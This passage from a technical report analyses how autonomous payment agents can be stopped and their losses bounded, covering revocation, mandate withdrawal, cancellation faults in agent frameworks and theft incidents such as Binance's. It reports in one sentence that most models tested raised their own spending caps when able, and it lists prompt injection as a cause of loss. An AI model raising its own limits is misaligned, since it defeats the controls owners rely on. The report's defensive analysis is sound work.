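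Revocation lists don't solve the whole problem either. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and warns that many users remain exposed until a compromised certificate expires, which can take 90 days. To shorten that exposure, Let's Encrypt has let any website choose certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, since January 2026. Google Trust Services also offers short-lived certificates (Help Net Security, *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*).

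The change is at an early stage. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum lifetime to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that takes effect on 15 March 2029.

Short-lived credentials leave less time to repair a failed renewal. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, considers it acceptable to renew about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, and recommends alerts for missed renewals. On that schedule, a 90-day certificate leaves 30 days for repairs, a six-day certificate about 53 hours, and a purchasing agent's one-hour token would leave 20 minutes. The firm running the agent would have to automate renewal and accept that an outage at the issuer could stop its orders within the hour.

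### What an offline charger can know

A car's contract certificate for Plug & Charge is harder to revoke than a website's certificate because the charger may be offline when the car arrives. Suppose the charger loses its connection on Monday and the mobility provider revokes the certificate on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the charger can still confirm that the certificate leads back to a trusted root, that it hasn't expired, and that the car has the matching private key. The charger may also have a stored revocation list, but Monday's list doesn't include the certificate.

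The charger can check the age of its revocation list, so its operator can set it to refuse contract payments once the list is more than a day old, or to accept them only up to a small amount. The first rule strands honest drivers during a long outage, and the second lets a thief charge a little at each disconnected station. An attacker may also cut the connection to keep a charger on an old list, so the payment rules shouldn't loosen the longer the charger is offline.

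A short-lived certificate would limit how long an offline charger could accept a withdrawn contract. If the car had to collect a new certificate every week, the limit would be seven days, provided the charger's clock was right. But a car that had spent two weeks offline in an underground garage would need a connection before it could charge by contract.

### Races on a blockchain

On a blockchain, cancelling an allowance is itself a transaction, and it can take effect too late. Suppose the firm has given Supplier A a $500 allowance and a thief steals the supplier's key. The firm sends a transaction that sets the allowance to zero. On networks that show waiting transactions publicly, the thief can see the cancellation and offer a higher fee to have a $500 withdrawal processed first.

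Reducing the allowance can increase the loss. If the firm changes it from $500 to $200, the thief can take $500 before the change and another $200 after it. The firm should set the allowance to zero and check how much the supplier's address has taken before granting a new one. Some services submit transactions without showing them publicly, which prevents the thief from reacting to the cancellation but doesn't help if the theft is already under way.

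To cancel an allowance, the firm also needs ether, or whatever currency the network uses for fees. It may be unable to cancel quickly if the agent's wallet holds only USDC and relies on a facilitator to pay its fees.

USDC lets a payer cancel an unused ERC-3009 authorisation by marking its nonce as used, but this takes a transaction. An authorisation valid for five minutes will usually expire before anyone notices a problem, whereas an ordinary allowance has no end date. A wallet service that has to approve every signature can refuse new ones immediately, without a transaction, but it can't recall earlier ones.

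### Whether an AP2 mandate can be withdrawn

AP2 version 0.2 describes no way for a user to withdraw a mandate before it expires. Its rules require verifiers to check the signatures and the limits, but not whether the user has withdrawn the mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* defines four errors that a verifier can return, none specific to a withdrawn mandate.

Developers could add this feature because AP2 allows a mandate to include any field from its credential format, and that format has a field that points to a status list. The list would help only if the merchant or the credential provider checked it, which AP2 doesn't require.

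For now, the firm's best option is to contact the credential provider, which can stop releasing payment tokens for the firm's card. The provider also has to deal with tokens that a supplier already holds. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* permits providers, networks and processors to invalidate these tokens as a defence against double spending, but doesn't require them to. If the provider doesn't act, the firm has to wait for the mandate to expire, which takes up to an hour in AP2's examples and up to a day for a daily budget. A later version of AP2 from the FIDO Alliance may include a way to withdraw a mandate.

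### Withdrawing one grant among several

When an agent has passed its authority on to other programs, revoking the original grant should stop every program that depends on that grant, but not work that someone else has authorised.

Suppose the firm's office and its warehouse each authorise a shared checkout program, which authorises a booking program at a delivery company. If the office withdraws its grant, both programs should keep working for the warehouse. A system that stops everything below the withdrawn grant would block the warehouse's orders too. If the office's grant was the only one, both programs should stop, but a system that can track only the firm's own programs would leave the booking program running.

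Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result as

programs that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

G is the network of grants, e is the withdrawn grant, and reach(G) contains every program connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of valid grants. The backslash means "except". A program therefore loses its authority only if every chain leading to it included the withdrawn grant.

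The rule has to treat simultaneous withdrawals as a group. If the office and the warehouse both withdraw their grants, the checkout program should lose its authority. A system that checks each withdrawal separately finds the other grant still in place each time and leaves the program authorised. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random networks with shared programs, this mistake left at least one program wrongly authorised in about 21% of the groups of withdrawals.

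VERA was also tested on 1,960 withdrawals replayed from workflows built for the study in LangGraph, a common framework for AI agents. Stopping everything below the withdrawn grant was correct in 35.7% of cases, and stopping only programs in the same organisation was correct in 49.0%. In 320 cases, a program had a second valid grant. VERA kept all 320 running, while the first method stopped all of them. VERA scored perfectly because the test used its rule to define the correct result. The simpler methods' error rates are more informative, but they come from designed workflows and may differ in real companies.

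VERA assumes that any one valid grant is enough, so it doesn't suit payments that need approval from both the office and the warehouse. It also doesn't cover how quickly notice of a withdrawal spreads. The firm still has to adjust the spending limits of programs that still hold a valid grant. If the office withdraws a grant that allowed $500 per order and the warehouse's grant allows $200, the checkout program should no longer be able to spend $500.

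### A queued order that outlives its grant

Even if the right programs lose their authority, an order they have already sent may still go through. Zhou and Zhang point out that delayed operations can outlast the approvals behind them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen even when every sign suggests that the agent has stopped.

In one example, two independent grants, A and B, authorise the same remote program. A task under grant A places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The owner of grant A then cancels the task, receives confirmation, revokes the token and sees that the local program has exited. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the remote program can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the remote program would prevent the purchase, but would also stop the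 legitimate work under grant B.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a fence at every place where an effect such as a payment becomes final. It works like this for the purchasing agent:

1. Every order carries the version number of the grant behind it. The office's current grant is version 7.
2. The office withdraws the grant. The system that issues grants retires version 7 and gives out no new authority under it.
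3. The payment gateway installs a fence that refuses any order under version 7, including one that has been in a queue since before the withdrawal.
4. The gateway issues a receipt for each version 7 payment that it accepted before the fence was in place, so that the firm knows exactly which ones went through.
5. An order that the warehouse has also authorised can continue, but only after the system checks the warehouse's current grant and attaches it to the order in place of the office's.

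Two services can each report that they have no work left while a message is still in transit between them. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent under the old grant with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

The system then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the old grant can cause no further payments and that the system has accounted for all earlier ones. "Not-Quiescent" means that the system has found something still active, such as an open order. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, for example because a provider doesn't reveal whether it has installed a fence. A timeout never changes "Not-Quiescent" or "Indeterminate" to "Quiescent". If a supplier offers no way to check, the verdict may stay "Indeterminate" for a long time, and the firm should then block the card as well.

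Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all had the expected outcome. In three of them, a late action went through because the system had only cancelled the task or only retired the grant. In the four cases with a fence, including one after a restart and one with a program with out-of-date information, the fence blocked the late action. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

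The tests ran on one local system with harmless actions, so they show that the design works as described but not that real payment companies could adopt it. Zhu and Wang argued from the definitions that token revocation and process exit are insufficient, without measuring either.

The fence also has to be somewhere it can still stop the payment. A fence at the firm's gateway can't stop a $420 card payment if the supplier has already obtained approval and plans to collect the money when it ships the boxes. The firm then has to ask the supplier or the card issuer to cancel the approval.

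### Payments after a cancelled run

An employee who sees the agent making a mistake will probably press a stop button first. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the effect of stopping in six open-source agent frameworks. Small test programs started an action, then cancelled it or let it time out, and recorded whether the action still took effect after the framework had reported a stop.

| Framework | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after a reported timeout |
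|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, with a blocking tool | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, with a blocking tool | No; it refuses to set a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI | Yes, with a blocking tool | No, but it reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect |
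| LangGraph.js | Yes, even with a non-blocking tool | Yes |

A blocking tool runs on its own thread until it finishes, and the framework can't interrupt it. The purchasing agent's $420 payment can therefore go through after the screen shows "cancelled". As after a timeout, the employee should check with the payment provider whether the payment went through before ordering again.

Pausing for approval has a similar weakness. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, a parallel action took effect while the first was waiting for approval. When real AI models controlled the agent, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan wrote the tasks for these runs to make this possible. On more natural tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem is probably less common in practice.

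Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each step of a program so that it can resume after a crash. Temporal avoided repeating completed actions, but a blocking action still took effect after cancellation. An action that regularly sent status updates to Temporal detected the cancellation and stopped.

Khan's solution, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all further actions from it. It blocked every violation that Khan measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond per action. Like the firm's payment gateway, it works only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. The test programs were the smallest that could show each fault, so the results establish that the faults exist but not how often they cause losses.

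### False alarms and forced revocation

Stopping an agent delays orders, which costs the firm money even when the alarm is real. If a day without the agent costs $300 in lost work and a thief could spend $2,000 that day, stopping is worthwhile on average when the chance of theft is above 15%. A stop is therefore justified if the alarm is right one time in five, but not if it is right one time in twenty. If the agent were limited to $100 a day, the same stop would cost more than it saved even if theft were certain.

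A temporary pause is less disruptive than revocation if the alarm proves false. The firm can set the agent's daily limit to zero at the gateway while someone investigates, then restore it within minutes, whereas revoking a certificate usually means issuing and distributing a new one. A pause at the gateway doesn't stop a thief who has copied a credential that works without the gateway, so in that case the firm also has to contact the issuer.

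Attackers may want to trigger a revocation. A competitor could send the agent suspicious orders until an automatic rule blocks it. Someone with a copy of the agent's key could use it once to trigger a signature-counter check, and the verifier would lock out the real agent too. A dishonest supplier could report another supplier's account as compromised to get more of the agent's orders. Automatic rules should therefore stop as little as possible, such as payments to one supplier or from one credential, and leave anything broader to a person.

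The greater danger comes after revocation, when the firm is in a hurry to get the agent working again. An attacker who has forced a revocation can pose as an employee and ask the bank to register the attacker's own key as a replacement. The attacker would then have a valid key that is not on any revocation list. The firm can let any employee pause the agent, but it should require at least as much proof to register a new key as it did for the first one.

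## Recorded losses and the maximum loss under combined controls

Few losses by autonomous payers are public, and most of those involve cryptocurrency, because anyone can see a theft on a blockchain. The largest began with a tampered developer tool on an engineer's computer.

### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times the loss at Bybit. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported unauthorised withdrawals through a service container (a packaged program on the company's servers) and no evidence of a leaked private key. Binance's signing service handles too many withdrawals a minute for a person to approve each one, so it is in effect a very large autonomous payer.

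In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) traces the break-in to June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who their colleagues were. In September they put another engineer through several rounds of fake job interviews, ending with a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers.

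One of the two was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token for deploying containers, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*. Binance had presumably issued that token after the June reset. Revoking the old credentials had worked but hadn't ended the campaign. Binance's report doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool, so the theft is weak evidence about the risks of AI agents in particular.

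The attackers deployed their container at 20:05 UTC. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that five wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to one of the attackers' addresses within four minutes.

On Ethereum, the attackers used EIP-7702, which lets an account run a contract's code. Each authorisation works for only one sequence number, and a busy wallet's number changes constantly, so they had the signing service sign 50 authorisations for consecutive numbers. 龙's *币安惊魂夜* explains that the transaction carrying these authorisations transferred no money. Less than four minutes later, the attackers' contract emptied the wallet of 167,464 ether and 63 other kinds of token in a single transaction.

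A cap on each transaction's amount would not have blocked those authorisations, because their amount was zero. The signing service needed a rule about the type of operation, such as refusing any delegation to a contract that isn't on an approved list. A cap on how much a single new address may receive would have helped with the XRP transfers.

The attackers took most of the money within about 40 minutes. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance cancelled the delegation at 00:10, more than four hours after the theft began. Onchain Diary attributes part of the delay to the wallet's multi-party signing, because no single key could cancel the delegation and staff had to work out a procedure on the spot. The attackers had rehearsed the theft twice with test wallets. Anyone who splits a key among several parties should also practise using it to cancel a delegation.

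By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The first address to receive the stolen tokens still held about $2 billion in frozen stablecoins a few days later. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

The clearest case of an AI agent losing money without a break-in is that of Lobstar Wilde. On 20 February 2026, according to the news site ForkLog, the developer Nik Pash gave the agent a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

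Two days later, a user on X asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's illness. The agent sent its entire holding of the new token, 52.4 million units. HodlFM valued them at $441,788 and reported that the recipient quickly sold them for just over $40,000. ForkLog put the value at about $250,000. The highest figure is about eleven times the lowest because a new token has too few buyers for that many units to sell at the quoted price.

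The explanations differ too. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, describes a software error that multiplied the intended amount by 1,000. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, so that it treated its whole holding as a recent purchase. In either case, a $500 cap enforced outside the agent would have stopped the transfer if the cap converted every token to dollars, but a cap on SOL alone would not have covered the memecoins.

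An allow-list would also have stopped the transfer, but it would have been a poor fit for an agent that later gave small token rewards to people on X.

### Three losses through keys and code

At the exchange Lighter, an attacker used a leaked API key, a secret that lets a program use an account. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked* cites blockchain researchers who estimate that one account lost about $10.4 million and a second may have lost $5.1 million. Lighter confirmed the leak but not the amounts. It says it kept the attacker from cashing out about $5 million by pausing withdrawals. The attacker had already converted $10.4 million to ether.

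OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a 2026 failure of Coldcard, a bitcoin hardware wallet, caused by a flaw in its firmware. The account is an AI-generated entry in an incident database, not an official finding. The flaw was in how software components worked together, and the manufacturer's AI review tools had missed it. As with ROCA and EUCLEAK, keeping the key in a separate device didn't protect it from flaws in that device's own code.

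In the fifth case, according to the security company Nominis, someone drained an Ethereum account on 3 October 2025 without obtaining its key. The owner had used EIP-7702 to delegate the account to a badly written contract, which had a function that anyone could call to move the account's money.

| Incident | Reported loss | Control that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | About $6.3 billion | Rules at the signing service on operation type and recipient |
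| Lobstar Wilde | $40,000 to $442,000, depending on valuation | Cap outside the agent |
| Lighter | About $10.4 million, possibly more | Protection and scope of the API key; the pause worked only in part |
| Coldcard | Over $100 million | Firmware of the device that held the keys |
| Delegated Ethereum account | Not published | Approved list of contract code |

### What five cases can show

These cases prove that each kind of failure happens, and the Binance theft shows how little time there may be to react. They can't show how often such failures occur, because nobody publishes the number of autonomous payers that ran without trouble. They also overrepresent cryptocurrency, because a company has no reason to announce that its agent bought the wrong office supplies by card.

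Only Lobstar Wilde's loss clearly came from an AI agent's own payment. The evidence for other agent failures is mostly experimental. Mao and colleagues collected 142 papers, protocol documents and reports, and derived from them 12 ways a fault in one part of a payment system can cause harm in another. They mark three as more speculative because few incidents or demonstrations support them directly.

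A firm therefore can't estimate its expected loss from past incidents, but it can calculate its maximum loss without assuming how likely an attack is.

### A bound on exposure

Let *B* be the balance the payer can reach and *C* the cap for each window of length *W*. *T* is the time from the start of the failure until the last verifier stops accepting payments, so it includes detection and every later delay in revocation. For a cap that resets at fixed times,

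loss ≤ min(*B*, *C* × (⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1))

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The formula adds 1 because a failure rarely starts exactly when a window does. A theft from Monday noon to Thursday noon lasts three days but falls on four calendar days, and the thief can spend the full cap on each.

With a rolling window, no 24-hour period can contain more than *C*. Three such periods cover the whole theft, so the "+ 1" disappears:

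loss ≤ min(*B*, *C* × ⌈*T*/*W*⌉)

The purchasing agent has a balance of $50,000 and a cap of $2,000 a day.

| Time until the last verifier stops | Calendar-day cap | Rolling 24-hour cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $4,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Three days | $8,000 | $6,000 | $50,000 |
| Thirty days | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The last row shows that a cap only slows a thief, who can still empty the account if nobody checks it for a month.

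Stopping the agent after one hour instead of 20 doesn't lower the maximum loss, because a thief can spend the whole day's cap in the first few minutes. A firm that can react within an hour gains more from a cap over a shorter window or from the token bucket described earlier, which allows at most $583 in an hour and $6,500 in three days.

*B* has to include any money that arrives during the failure. Lobstar Wilde's owner put in $50,000, but gifts from strangers raised the amount the agent could lose far above that.

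The bound is most useful when normal spending is small compared with the balance. The purchasing agent's daily cap is 4% of its account. Binance processed $4.649 billion in withdrawals in nine and a half hours on 1 November, when many customers were taking their money out. A daily cap high enough for that day would have let through almost three quarters of the amount stolen. An exchange therefore has to rely more on per-recipient limits and on rules about what its wallets may sign.

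### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes that *C* stays fixed. If the agent can edit its own cap, or read the email containing the code to change it, an attacker can raise the cap to $50,000 and take everything in one payment. Most of the models that Breckenridge and colleagues tested raised their own caps when they could.

Several credentials can also share one account. Suppose the agent has a card token, a bank token and a wallet key that all draw on the $50,000, each with its own rolling cap of $2,000 a day. The maximum loss is then $6,000 in an hour and $18,000 in three days. Replacing a credential can raise the maximum if the new one's spending count starts at zero. The firm should therefore count spending for the whole account rather than for each credential.

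The most serious problem is a payment route that bypasses the enforcement point, because *C* does not limit payments made that way. Examples include a card number saved in the agent's browser and a standing allowance on a blockchain. The Binance delegation was a particularly bad case because, once the signing service had approved a zero-value operation, the attackers' contract could move the wallet's tokens without further approval. Where such a route exists, the maximum loss is the limit on that route or, if there is none, the whole balance.

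A firm can test for all three problems before an attack by having the agent try to raise its own cap, spend through every credential at once, and pay with the gateway switched off. If any payment above the cap succeeds, the table's figures don't apply.

### Theft and unwanted purchases

The bound limits how much money can leave the account, but not who receives it. Without an allow-list, the $6,000 that can leave in three days may all go to a thief. If the agent can pay only its ten suppliers, the same attack produces up to $6,000 in unwanted orders, for which the firm normally receives goods. If the suppliers took everything back for a 15% fee, the firm would lose $900 plus the time spent on returns.

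Part of the loss can still be theft, through a dishonest supplier or a changed delivery address. A rolling cap of $600 a week for each supplier would limit a single dishonest supplier to taking $600 in those three days. It would not stop an attacker from ordering from all ten suppliers and having everything delivered to the same place.

The allow-list may deter a thief who wants money, but not a competitor or a disgruntled former employee who only wants to cause harm.

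### A stolen charging contract

The electric car needs a separate calculation because its contract may have no balance to run out. The driver pays an invoice afterwards, so *B* drops out of the formula, and only the cap and the stopping time limit the loss.

Suppose a thief copies the car's contract key and uses it to charge other cars. The calculation assumes the following:

- Each session delivers at most 80 kWh, a nearly full charge for a large battery.
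- Electricity costs €0.60 per kWh, with no parking or idle fees.
- The mobility provider accepts at most four sessions in any 24 hours.
- Every charger stops accepting the contract two days after the theft begins.

One session costs at most 80 × €0.60 = €48. Four sessions a day cost at most €192, or €384 over two days. If the provider counted sessions by calendar day, the theft could fall on three days and cost up to €576.

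The maximum loss depends mostly on the limit of four sessions, which is an assumption and not a feature of Plug & Charge. Without it, the thief could give copies of the key to many drivers, who could all charge at once. To enforce the limit, the provider has to count sessions across every operator's chargers. A charger that is offline can't report its sessions, so sessions there could exceed the daily limit and continue after the two days.

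If the driver noticed the theft only on a monthly invoice, *T* would be about 30 days and the maximum loss would rise to €5,760. A message to the driver's phone after every session would probably shorten *T* to a day or two. The contract pays only for charging, so the thief can't easily turn it into cash.

### The five causes of loss

In the table below, "limits" means a control caps the loss without preventing it, and a dash means it has little or no effect. The first column assumes that the thief has only the agent's own key, not a main key that can change the wallet's rules. The other entries assume that the payer can't change or bypass the control. No control in the table reliably stops an approved supplier from cheating the first time.

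| Control | Stolen key | Altered software | Prompt injection | Dishonest supplier | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed keys | Stop most copying | – | – | – | – |
| Secure boot, signed firmware, attestation | Stop use on other machines, if the verifier requires attestation | Stop software altered before startup | – | – | – |
| Scoped credentials with an allow-list | Stop payments to strangers | Stop payments to strangers | Stop payments to strangers | Limit the amount | Stop payments to unlisted accounts |
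| Signed payment mandates | Limit | Limit | Limit, if the mandate is right | Provide evidence | Limit |
| Wallet permissions | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Spending limits | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Policy engine and human approval | Limit, if the key doesn't work without the gateway | Limit | Stop payments that break a rule | Limit | Stop duplicates the engine can recognise |
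| Audit trails | Detect payments missing from the log | Detect unusual payments | Detect unwanted orders, if someone checks them | Detect missing or poor goods | Detect duplicates and wrong amounts |
| Revocation | Stops further payments | Stops further payments | Stops further payments | Stops further payments to that supplier | Stops repeated errors |
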